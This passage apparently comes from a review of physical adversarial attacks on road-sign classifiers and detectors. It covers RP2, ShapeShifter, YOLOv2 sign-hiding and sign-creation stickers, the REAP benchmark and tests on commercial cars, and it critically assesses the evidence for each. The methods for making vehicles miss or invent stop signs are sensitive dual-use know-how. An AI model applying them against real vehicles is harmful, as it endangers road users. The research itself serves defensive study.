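The second group's method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), was designed from the start for a moving camera. Its aim is to make a classifier give a stop sign a label of the attacker's choice, such as "Speed Limit 45". In the final version of their paper, Eykholt and colleagues solve

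$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the sign's colours. The last term measures how well the attack works. The loss $J$ is small when the classifier $f_\theta$ gives the altered image the target label $y^*$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over many images $x_i$ of the same kind of sign. The distribution $X^V$ mixes photographs of real signs with synthetic variations, made by cropping the sign at random, changing its brightness or transforming its shape.

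The mask $M_x$ keeps the pattern off the background and determines what the attack looks like. An octagonal mask produces a poster that covers the whole sign, usually with faint changes that make the sign look faded. A mask made of letters or small rectangles produces stickers that look like graffiti, with much stronger changes in a smaller area.

The alignment function $T_i$ moves the pattern with the sign. If the sign is tilted to the left in photograph $x_i$, $T_i$ tilts the pattern the same way, so it covers the same part of the sign that a real sticker would. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), had no such function and added the same $\delta$ to every image. A real sticker would behave this way only if the sign were in the same position in every image. The researchers had cropped and resized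 the images beforehand, which would have made this roughly true, and their critics soon focused on the cropping.

The first term keeps the change small, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $p = 1$, the optimiser tends to concentrate the changes in a few places. Eykholt and colleagues used this to find the parts of the sign to which the classifier was most sensitive, then placed the masks for their rectangular stickers over those parts. The remaining term, the non-printability score (NPS), penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

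### Laboratory and drive-by tests

The team attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common American road signs and was correct on 91% of its test images. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German road-sign dataset, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones, and was correct on 95.7%. Both took images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

For the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. At 5 feet they used angles of up to 60 degrees, but from 25 feet onwards they photographed the sign only head-on. For the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and approached at no more than 20 miles per hour. They then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the target label to the altered sign and had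 correctly labelled an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

| Attack | Classifier | Target label | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Art-like stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | – |
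| Poster on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | – |
| Art-like stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

The art-like stickers were black and white rectangles, and the graffiti stickers spelled "LOVE HATE". Evtimov and colleagues think the rectangles did better because they covered the sensitive parts of the sign, whereas the shape of the letters determined where the graffiti went. The classifier also mislabeled the other four photographs of the right-turn sign, three of them as "Added Lane", another warning sign that looks similar.

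The failures were mostly at close range, which was not the pattern that Lu and colleagues had predicted. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at 10 feet or less, and succeeded in every photograph taken from 15 feet or farther. In the drive-by tests, the art-like stickers failed mainly when the car was within about 5 feet of the sign, which Evtimov and colleagues consider too late for a car to react. A majority vote over the frames would therefore have chosen the attacker's label for most of the approach. This undermines the idea that voting is a sufficient defence, at least for a system that classifies cropped signs.

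These samples are small, however. An attack that works 85% of the time would still succeed in all 15 of 15 photographs about one time in eleven, so the 100% results do not show that the attack always works. The 33 drive-by frames are weaker evidence than 33 independent trials would be, because they came from two consecutive videos of one sign on a straight track. The researchers also adjusted the stickers by hand after early trials, so the success rates partly reflect manual tuning.

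The classifiers were research models too. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) observe that studies of such attacks had generally tested only academic models, and describe their measurements on commercial sign-recognition systems as the first on a large scale. RP2 remains a benchmark. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), for example, compares it with newer attacks, but reports finding no public code for choosing the sticker positions and so reuses those published for stop signs.

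### One microwave and one coffee mug

To show that RP2 was not limited to road signs, Eykholt and colleagues also computed one sticker for a microwave oven and another for a coffee mug. This time they attacked Inception v3, which they had not trained themselves. The microwave's target label was "phone", and the attack succeeded from nine of ten positions between 2 and 20 feet away, failing only at 15 feet. The mug's target label was "cash machine", and the attack succeeded from 10 of 14 positions between 8 and 32 inches away. From the other four, all at least 24 inches away, the classifier still mislabeled the mug, as a pitcher.

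These results show that the method works on different kinds of object, but each sticker was made for one particular microwave or mug. RP2's objective averaged over different views of that object. Other mugs may be taller, narrower, patterned or transparent, and the paper reports no test of the sticker on a second one. The 71.4% success rate, measured on one mug in 14 positions, therefore does not show how often the sticker would work on mugs in general. This limitation matters less for stop signs because they look almost identical.

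### Standard detectors still see the signs

In October 2017 the Illinois group ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other team's published photographs and videos of altered stop signs (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. YOLO missed small, distant signs more often than Faster R-CNN did, whether or not the signs were altered.

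Lu and colleagues gave no success rates because they considered the result too obvious to need statistics. Shepherd, in a later summary in *Three Paper Thursday*, puts the attack's success rate against the detectors at zero per cent, which is more precise than the evidence supports.

They regarded the attack on a classifier as a stand-in for an attack on a detector, because a car's camera records whole scenes and something has to find the sign before a classifier can label it. In the RP2 tests, the researchers did this by cropping the images, and Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why the crops were a poor substitute for a detector's boxes.

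Close cropping removes much of the variation that a moving camera creates. If a sign is 200 pixels wide in one photograph and 50 in another, a tight crop and a resize to 32 × 32 pixels make it fill both images, which then differ mainly in how much detail the camera captured. Resizing can also hide slant. A sign viewed at an angle of 60 degrees looks about half as wide as it does head-on, but stretching the crop into a square roughly restores its proportions. Cropping also centres the sign, so the pattern always appears in about the same place. On this view, the images from the 15 camera positions varied much less by the time they reached the classifier.

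Some effects of the viewing angle remained after cropping. Evtimov and colleagues had noticed that their stickers still looked narrower at steep angles after resizing, and the attacks failed at some angles. But Lu and colleagues were right that the success rates did not measure how well a pattern withstands changes of scale or position when nobody crops the image by hand.

The second reason was image size. A 32 × 32 image has only 1,024 pixels, nearly all of which belong to the sign after a close crop, so an attacker may need to change relatively few of them. Lu and colleagues compared this with YOLO, where each prediction uses at least 64 × 64 pixels, or 4,096. They based that figure on the first YOLO, which divides a 448 × 448 image into a 7 × 7 grid. YOLOv2 has smaller cells, but it also uses information from well beyond each cell, so each prediction still depends on more pixels than a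 32 × 32 image contains.

Detectors also place their boxes loosely. A box the same size as the sign but shifted right by a third of its width overlaps two thirds of the sign, and together the two cover four thirds of the sign's area. The intersection over union is therefore 0.5, which is enough to count as a correct detection in many benchmarks. The detector's classifier must therefore recognize signs in many positions within the box, and a pattern has to fool it in all of them. Lu and colleagues suspected that these shifts would disrupt most adversarial patterns. They added that a detector can use the sign's surroundings, which a close crop removes.

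These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not show which is correct. A simpler explanation is that nobody had optimised the patterns for these detectors. RP2 had computed the patterns on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so running them on YOLO and Faster R-CNN tested whether they transferred to other models. Detectors may also be inherently harder to fool, but checking that required computing a pattern on a detector and testing it on the same one.

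### The answer with random crops

The RP2 team did not dispute that the detectors still found the signs. In a comment on Shepherd's article, they wrote that they had never claimed to fool detectors, that there was no reason to expect this attack to do so, and that they had cleared up the misunderstanding with the Illinois group. They had attacked what they called a standard procedure for recognising road signs, in which a system crops the sign, resizes it and classifies the result.

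Lu and colleagues found such an attack of no particular interest in itself, since no application needs a classifier for signs that someone has already cropped. This objection is reasonable for a classifier on its own, but in a system that detects signs and then classifies them, the classifier does receive cropped signs. The important question there is whether the pattern still works when the crops are less exact.

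In the final version of the RP2 paper, Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that they had controlled every crop by hand so that the test images matched the images used to compute the pattern. They then retested the art-like stickers with pseudo-random crops that always included most or all of the sign. The share of images that received the target label fell from 100% to an average of 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong label, LISA-CNN still misclassified 90% of the images and GTSRB-CNN misclassified all of them.

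With random crops, the attacker could choose the wrong label less reliably, so exact cropping had made the attack look more controllable than it was. But the classifiers still failed to recognise the stop sign almost every time, so exact cropping does not explain those failures. This answers the objection about shifted boxes fairly well. It answers the wider criticism only partly, because the images were still small, contained little background and went to a model that did not have to find the sign. The paper also does not give the number of random crops behind these averages.

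### A "sheet" of errors

Lu and colleagues had a theoretical reason for doubting that the RP2 signs withstood changes of view. They treat every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes the image, so a 32 × 32 colour image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of adversarial images in this space, which look ordinary to a person but receive the wrong label.

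An accurate classifier rarely makes mistakes on test images, so a random natural image must have only a small probability of belonging to $\mathcal{A}$. But each image in $\mathcal{A}$ looks like a plausible photograph, so it is not individually improbable. Lu and colleagues infer that $\mathcal{A}$ occupies a small volume. Parts of $\mathcal{A}$ must still lie near most images, because an optimiser can easily find an adversarial image close to almost any ordinary one. Lu and colleagues therefore picture $\mathcal{A}$ as bubbles or thin tubes of wrong labels that run throughout the space of images.

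A physical pattern that works from every view requires more than one nearby point in $\mathcal{A}$. As the camera moves, the image of the altered sign changes with two viewing angles, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a scale $s$. If $I(\alpha, \beta, s)$ is the resulting image, then the attack works throughout a range of views $V$ only if

$$\{\, I(\alpha, \beta, s) : (\alpha, \beta, s) \in V \,\} \subset \mathcal{A}.$$

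Three numbers can vary independently, so these images form a three-dimensional surface, which Lu and colleagues call a three-parameter "sheet". If such patterns are easy to find for any sign, a sheet of this kind must lie near most images. This puzzled them because networks are trained to label images correctly, and nothing in that training obviously requires their mistakes to stay the same as the camera moves. Isolated errors would be easier to understand than errors that persist across a range of angles and distances.

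Lu and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that because training images show objects from many views, a network may learn to treat those views alike, and its mistakes may then carry over between views as its correct answers do. They could not rule this out, but they thought it needed strong evidence because it implies that networks generalise better across views than across labels. They preferred the simpler explanation that close cropping had removed most of the differences in slant and scale. The views would then be almost the same image, and no large sheet would be necessary.

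The puzzle is weaker than it appears, because $\mathcal{A}$ can contain a sheet even if its volume is small. A three-dimensional surface has no volume in a space of 3,072 dimensions, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness would have no volume in a room. RP2 and EOT also search specifically for a pattern that causes errors across many views, and they can adjust many pixels to find one. The existence of a few such patterns would therefore be little evidence of how the network's other errors are arranged.

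At the end of October 2017, Athalye and colleagues presented a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mislabelled from many sides. This was also evidence against the cropping explanation. Cropping a photo does not change the angle it was taken from, so some patterns evidently do withstand large changes of angle, though the turtle was a weaker test of distance.

In December 2017, both groups published results on the separate question of whether a pattern could fool a detector. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented stop signs that Faster R-CNN missed under suitable conditions, although the changes to the signs had to be large. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) reported stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO in almost every frame of a video. The team had first simulated a wider range of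 conditions than their attack on classifiers had required.

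## Stop signs and object detectors

To hide a stop sign from a detector, a pattern has to push the score of every box on the sign below the detection threshold. Suppose twenty boxes cover a sign and a pattern suppresses each of them 95% of the time. If each box were suppressed independently, all twenty would be suppressed only about 36% of the time. The actual rate is higher because boxes on the same sign share most of their pixels and so tend to be suppressed together.

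The sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches, so the pattern has to fool the detector in different boxes from one moment to the next. In early trials, Eykholt and colleagues found that a pattern stopped working when they moved the sign from its original position in the image, probably because a detector also uses the surroundings. Many detectors resize the features inside each proposed box, and Lu and colleagues suspected that this could break up an adversarial pattern.

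Three attacks published between December 2017 and the summer of 2018 overcame these obstacles to different degrees.

### Three printed patterns against Faster R-CNN

After testing patterns that others had computed on classifiers, Lu and colleagues computed their own on Faster R-CNN. They filmed 22 videos while approaching stop signs and took five frames from each. They used twelve videos to compute a pattern, five to decide when to stop the computation, and five to test the result. In every frame, they marked the sign's eight corners by hand and used these points to calculate how to stretch a flat octagonal design to fit the sign. They also scaled the pattern's brightness to match the light in the frame.

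The optimiser lowered the detector's average "stop sign" score across the training frames. Lu and colleagues also tried targeting only the highest-scoring proposal, which worked slightly less well. Each step changed a pixel by one unit on the 0-to-255 scale, because the optimisation often stalled with larger steps. Producing a pattern took hundreds or thousands of steps.

A tiny change was enough to hide the sign in a single picture, but a pattern that had to work in every frame needed large, obvious changes. Lu and colleagues made three such patterns, glued prints of them to a real sign and filmed them from a passing car. The table gives the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN detected the sign. The last column is for an unaltered sign nearby.

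| Pattern | Pasted in digitally | Printed | Unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no penalty on the size of the change | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2: with a penalty | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3: with a penalty, but many more steps | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns were very effective digitally. Faster R-CNN detected printed versions of the first two about as often as the real sign. It detected the printed third pattern, which looked much more extreme, clearly less often, but still in more than a third of the frames.

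Even that success depended on the background. With trees behind the signs, the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the real one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the real one in 80 of 128. The pattern had no visible effect in the closest frames against the sky, where the detector found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames and the real one in 45 of 51. Lu and colleagues suspect that the pattern contrasted poorly with the trees, so part of its success may have been ordinary camouflage. However, the real sign was 20 inches wide and the altered one 30, which should have made the real one harder to detect.

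When they confined the changes to part of the sign, the attack worked only occasionally, and only on distant signs in stored images.

They also attacked a face detector, partly because faces vary more than stop signs. However, their data were five videos of one still face. With small changes, the detector missed the face in all 60 training frames but found it in 16 of 20 test frames. With large changes, the detector found the face in only 1 of the 20 test frames. The experiment shows that a pattern for a curved object also needs large changes to work from new views, but it does not test a pattern on a second person.

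### ShapeShifter

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, set a harder goal, which was to make Faster R-CNN report a particular wrong object in place of the stop sign. In slightly simplified notation, they solved

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(F_{r_i}(M_t(x, x')),\, y'\big)\Big] + c\,\lVert x' - x_o \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $x'$ is the altered sign and $x_o$ the original. The operation $M_t$ randomly moves, rotates and rescales the altered sign and pastes it onto a background photograph $x$, so the expectation applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to whole scenes. The regions $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the proposals that Faster R-CNN's first stage passes to the second. The loss $L$ is small when the second stage gives a proposal the attacker's label $y'$, and the sum averages this loss over all the proposals.

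Faster R-CNN prunes overlapping proposals before the second stage, which is a problem for backpropagation. Backpropagation needs gradual changes, but a slight change to a pixel either leaves the list of proposals as it was or removes a box altogether. At each step, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage normally on the current pattern, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and adjusted the sign only to change the labels that the second stage gave them. They justify this shortcut only by its results.

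The constant $c$ sets how closely the altered sign must resemble the original. A lower value makes the pattern work more reliably on camera but also makes it more conspicuous, and values low enough for a robust attack produced signs that people found hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues solved this by changing only the red area and leaving the white lettering intact. They reasoned that people notice colour changes more on light surfaces, and that the word "STOP" would still be readable on a strange red background.

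The researchers made three stop signs: one meant to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one to produce any wrong result. They chose people and sports balls because both are fairly similar to stop signs in size and shape. They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They ignored detections with a confidence below 30%, which made success harder than under the software's default threshold of 50%.

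| Sign | Target label | Any wrong label or no detection |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 13 of 15 (87%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| "Sports ball" | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| No target | – | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The detector often labelled the "sports ball" sign a cake. Less conspicuous versions of the signs did much worse, and the "person" version succeeded in only 2 of 15 positions.

All three signs failed at 60 degrees, where the detector correctly reported a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.70. Chen and colleagues explain that their random transformations did not include this kind of slant. They tested this angle only once per sign, at 5 feet.

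In the drive-by test, each altered sign stood beside a real one in a car park, and a car approached from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles per hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame.

| Sign | Frames | "Stop sign" | Target label | Another label | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| No target | 367 | 0 | – | 6 | 361 |

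In one of the 161 frames, the detector reported an apple as well as a sports ball. In most frames it reported nothing, although the method was meant to produce wrong labels. Because a real sign stood alongside, neither distance nor poor light can explain the misses, which makes this the most convincing early demonstration against a detector. Still, the evidence for each pattern comes from a single drive. At 24 frames per second, 405 frames last only 17 seconds, and neighbouring frames are almost identical.

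The patterns transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of each sign through seven other detectors trained on the same COCO photographs, for 105 tests per sign. The detectors still found a stop sign in 60 tests of the "person" pattern, 75 of the "sports ball" pattern and 102 of the untargeted one. Results varied greatly even between versions of Faster R-CNN. One recognized the stop sign with the "person" pattern in 1 of 15 photographs and another in all 15, so a shared general design did not predict whether the attack would transfer.

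### Hiding a stop sign from YOLOv2

Eykholt and colleagues adapted RP2, their earlier attack on sign classifiers, to YOLOv2. For the disappearance attack they solved

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\, TV(M_x \cdot \delta) + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\Big[J_d\big(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta),\, y^*\big)\Big],$$

$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P\big(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)\big).$$

$P$ is the probability of class $y$, here a stop sign, in box $b$ of grid cell $s$. The loss $J_d$ is the highest such probability in the image. The optimiser lowers the probability in the highest-probability box until another box has a higher one, then lowers that one.

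Minimising the maximum score matches the attacker's aim more closely than minimising the average. For example, if six boxes cover the sign and the threshold is 0.25, one pattern might leave scores of 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while another leaves all six at 0.2. The first has the lower average, 0.1, but the detector still reports the sign. The second has the lower maximum and hides the sign. However, minimising the maximum uses only one box per image at each optimisation step. Lu and colleagues found the average slightly better in practice, so the choice probably matters less than the example suggests.

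In each round, the program placed the sign at a random position and angle and moved the pattern in the same way, so that the pattern would still work when the sign moved. This was simpler than fitting a pattern to photographs of tilted signs, as the original RP2 had done. The original penalty on the size of the change had produced blocky, pixelated patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away, so Eykholt and colleagues replaced it with total variation.

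Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers near its top and bottom. Each video began 30 feet from the sign and ended when the sign left the picture. The table shows how often the detector failed to report a stop sign. They computed the patterns on YOLOv2 only, so the results for Faster R-CNN measure how well the patterns transfer to a different detector.

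| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 frames (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLOv2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The stickers worked especially badly when the sign was partly outside the picture, presumably because one of the two stickers was missing. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles also weakened the attack. In those conditions the camera recorded only the sign's outline, general colour and lettering. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that an attacker would then have to change the outline, for example by attaching something to the edge.

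The detection thresholds partly explain why the indoor transfer rate was higher than ShapeShifter's. The Faster R-CNN software discarded any detection below 80% confidence, compared with 10% for YOLOv2, so it was more likely to miss a sign. Eykholt and colleagues also don't report how often it missed an unaltered sign, so some of the misses might have happened without the attack.

### Creating a stop sign

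The same paper introduced the creation attack, in which a sticker makes YOLOv2 detect a stop sign where there is none. The optimiser first raises a box's objectness score above 0.2, then raises the probability of the class "stop sign". With the detection threshold at 0.1, a box with an objectness of 0.2 counts as a detection once the class probability exceeds 0.5, since $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The program pastes the sticker at random places during optimisation.

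Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The results depended on the sticker's size, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. The researchers call them preliminary and suspect that the attack varied so much because they had included fewer transformations in the optimisation.

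### How the attacks use the sign's design

Attacks that alter a stop sign depend on knowing what the sign looks like and, above all, on its being flat. Apart from lighting and lens effects, two photographs of a flat object differ only by a perspective transformation, which four pairs of matching points determine. Lu and colleagues could therefore use eight marked corners to carry a pattern from one frame to the next, whereas for a face they had to reconstruct a three-dimensional model. Chen and colleagues say they chose stop signs partly because the signs are flat and can be printed on paper, but a dog printed on paper does not look like a real dog.

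The standard octagon also fixes where the pattern can go. Lu's and Chen's designs and Eykholt's poster fill the same outline on every sign. Eykholt's stickers always go in the same two places, and Eykholt and colleagues used a full-size print as a stencil to position them. ShapeShifter also relies on colour. It restricts the pattern to the red area, which works only because every sign has the same red background and white letters. Chen and colleagues left choosing suitable areas on other objects to future work. The creation attack is the exception, as it needs only a flat surface.

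Thys and colleagues were therefore right that earlier attacks on stop signs had used the signs' known structure. But nobody had tried the same methods without that structure, so it was unclear whether the attacks needed it.

Stop signs are not all uniform, however. Chen and colleagues show four examples from COCO with foreign lettering, graffiti, stickers or snow, and their detector recognised all of them with confidences between 64% and 99%. The tests of adversarial patterns so far had used only a few real signs, so they don't show whether a single pattern works on many.

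### A test on 14,651 signs

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) reports that attacks on the stop-sign class of general detectors soon became less popular. Other researchers attacked dedicated sign-recognition models or used less conspicuous changes, such as shadows and imitation raindrops. The early studies used small samples, a limitation that *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) tried to address with a much larger test.

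They took 14,651 road signs from street photographs and calculated how a patch would look on each one. One transformation gave the patch the sign's perspective. Another changed its colours to $\alpha P + \beta$, where $P$ is the patch and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ match the contrast and brightness of the sign in the photograph. The test is digital, but they checked it against 44 pairs of real photographs, taken with and without a printed patch. They computed one patch for each of 100 classes of sign, using only five photographs per class, and tested it on the rest.

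The table gives the average share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. In adversarial training, engineers train the detector on images that contain adversarial patches.

| Detector | No patch | 10 × 10 inches | 10 × 20 inches | Two of 10 × 20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 35.4% | 62.8% |
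| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0% | 22.5% | 27.1% | 57.7% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs are less effective than earlier work had suggested. Their results support this for the smallest patch, which raised the error rate of the ordinary detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points. But the largest patch, which they describe as close in size to those in earlier studies, made the same detectors fail on half to almost three quarters of the signs. The early success rates are therefore believable, but they required a very conspicuous patch.

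Adversarial training was a strong defence for two of the three detectors. Oddly, DINO did better with patches than without them. Hingun and colleagues think it had adapted too closely to the patches in its training, and they ask for more research before anyone relies on the result.

Lighting mattered more than perspective. Leaving out the colour adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF, because the patch then kept its full contrast even on a sign in deep shade. Tests with a clean drawing of a sign also exaggerated the threat. In a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 classes, the smallest patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 73.1% of the artificial signs and 39.2% of the real ones.

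Sharing a patch between signs also lowered the success rate. Against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, one patch per class succeeded on 5.1% of signs, while a separate patch for each sign succeeded on 16.0%. For YOLOF, the figures were 17.7% and 28.2%. The comparison cannot separate the effect of variety among signs from that of changes in view and scene, because a patch for an individual sign has to work on only that sign and in only one photograph, with one angle, background and kind of light.

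### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers keep their systems closed, so attacks on real cars usually depend on transfer from other models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool the sign recognition of a commercial car in real driving conditions. It claimed to be the first such success, but the result covers only one system.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The researchers rebuilt RP2 and two later disappearance attacks, SIB and FTE, and computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and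 sign. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park in sunny weather.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, one using RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB computed on YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. For stop signs alone, the attack worked in 2 of 12 combinations.

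This is the best evidence about real cars, but Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct the three attacks, with help from the original researchers, because nobody had published the code. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car from five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

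They also discovered that some cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work during the whole approach, because one short detection is enough for the car to store it. A creation attack needs to succeed only once. If the approach consists of $m$ stretches of road, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds on stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$, then

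$$P_{\text{disappear}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% on each, a disappearance attack works 3% of the time and a creation attack 97%.

Hiding a stop sign in most frames is not enough to fool a car with this kind of memory. Eykholt and colleagues had assumed it would be, because they expected a car to normally follow the majority of its detections. Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks and retested them on the models the attacks were designed for. RP2 fooled its target in all frames between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. Its average was 56.8%, but by Wang and colleagues' formula it would hide the sign from a car with a memory only 6.6% of the time. For SIB, the average was 87.1% and the formula gave 45.1%. The formula multiplies the success rates at different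 distances as if they were independent, so it may underestimate the attacks if they work throughout some drives towards the sign and fail throughout others.

Memory cannot be the whole reason the attacks failed on real cars. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car fooled by any attack had memory. Weak transfer, which Chen and colleagues had already found between research models, is a simpler explanation for much of the result.

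Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* by optimising one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and continually adjusting the weight of each. They then tested it digitally on SSD, a detector they had not used in the optimisation. On COCO, SSD's mean average precision was 52.07 with a plain white patch, 37.47 with the strongest earlier patch and 32.08 with theirs. The gain is modest, and it is weak evidence about stop signs because they trained the patch on a dataset of pedestrians, and stop signs appeared only as scenery in a driving simulator. They also show examples of tests with printed patches but give no success rates.

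### Removing the sign instead

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that this needs no knowledge of machine learning, works on every detector and from every angle, and already happens. Putting a bag over the sign or covering it with a picture of another sign would be almost as easy. They add that signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope safely with a missing sign anyway. A safeguard against missing signs, such as a map of known junctions, would presumably also protect the car from an adversarial pattern.

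The usual reply is that a subtle attack can last longer. Gilmer and colleagues concede that an attacker may gain deniability or more time before anyone discovers the change. Drivers notice a fallen sign and somebody will report it, but they can still read a sign with a few odd stickers, so it may stay up for weeks while cars with the vulnerable detector keep missing it.

This reply depends on how well the pattern is disguised. The patterns that worked best were large, and Chen and colleagues expect that people would probably notice theirs but might take it for art or vandalism. Eykholt's stickers are better disguised because graffiti on signs is common, but they were the weaker attack outdoors. Most patterns do not transfer between models, so the attacker would also need a good copy of the car's model. Gilmer and colleagues are right that removing the sign is more practical for someone who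 just wants to cause a crash at one junction.

The objection applies less to creation attacks. Human drivers would also see a fake stop sign, but a sticker that looks meaningless to them could make only automated cars brake. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, SIB's version of this attack would succeed against a car with a memory 87.6% of the time on the model it was designed for, and 64.2% on average across six other models. The corresponding figures for hiding a sign were 45.1% and 12.4%.

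## Patches made to work in any scene

The researchers who attacked stop signs knew in advance which object they would alter. Another line of research, begun in 2016, looked for patterns that work on pictures of almost anything. This work is the hardest test of the claim by Thys and colleagues that earlier attacks had avoided varied targets. Their abstract applies the claim to both classifiers and detectors, but their review of earlier work limits it to detectors. The difference matters because the same review credits *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which attacked classifiers, with using many different images to build in "intra-class robustness".

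### One change for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single faint change could fool a classifier on nearly all photographs. They looked for a perturbation $v$ that satisfies

$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images and $k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives image $x$. The first condition keeps the change small. The second requires the change to alter the label of at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all images.

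Their program goes through a set of images one at a time. If $v$ already changes an image's label, the program moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to $v$, and shrinks $v$ if it has become too large. It repeats the pass until $v$ changes the labels of enough images.

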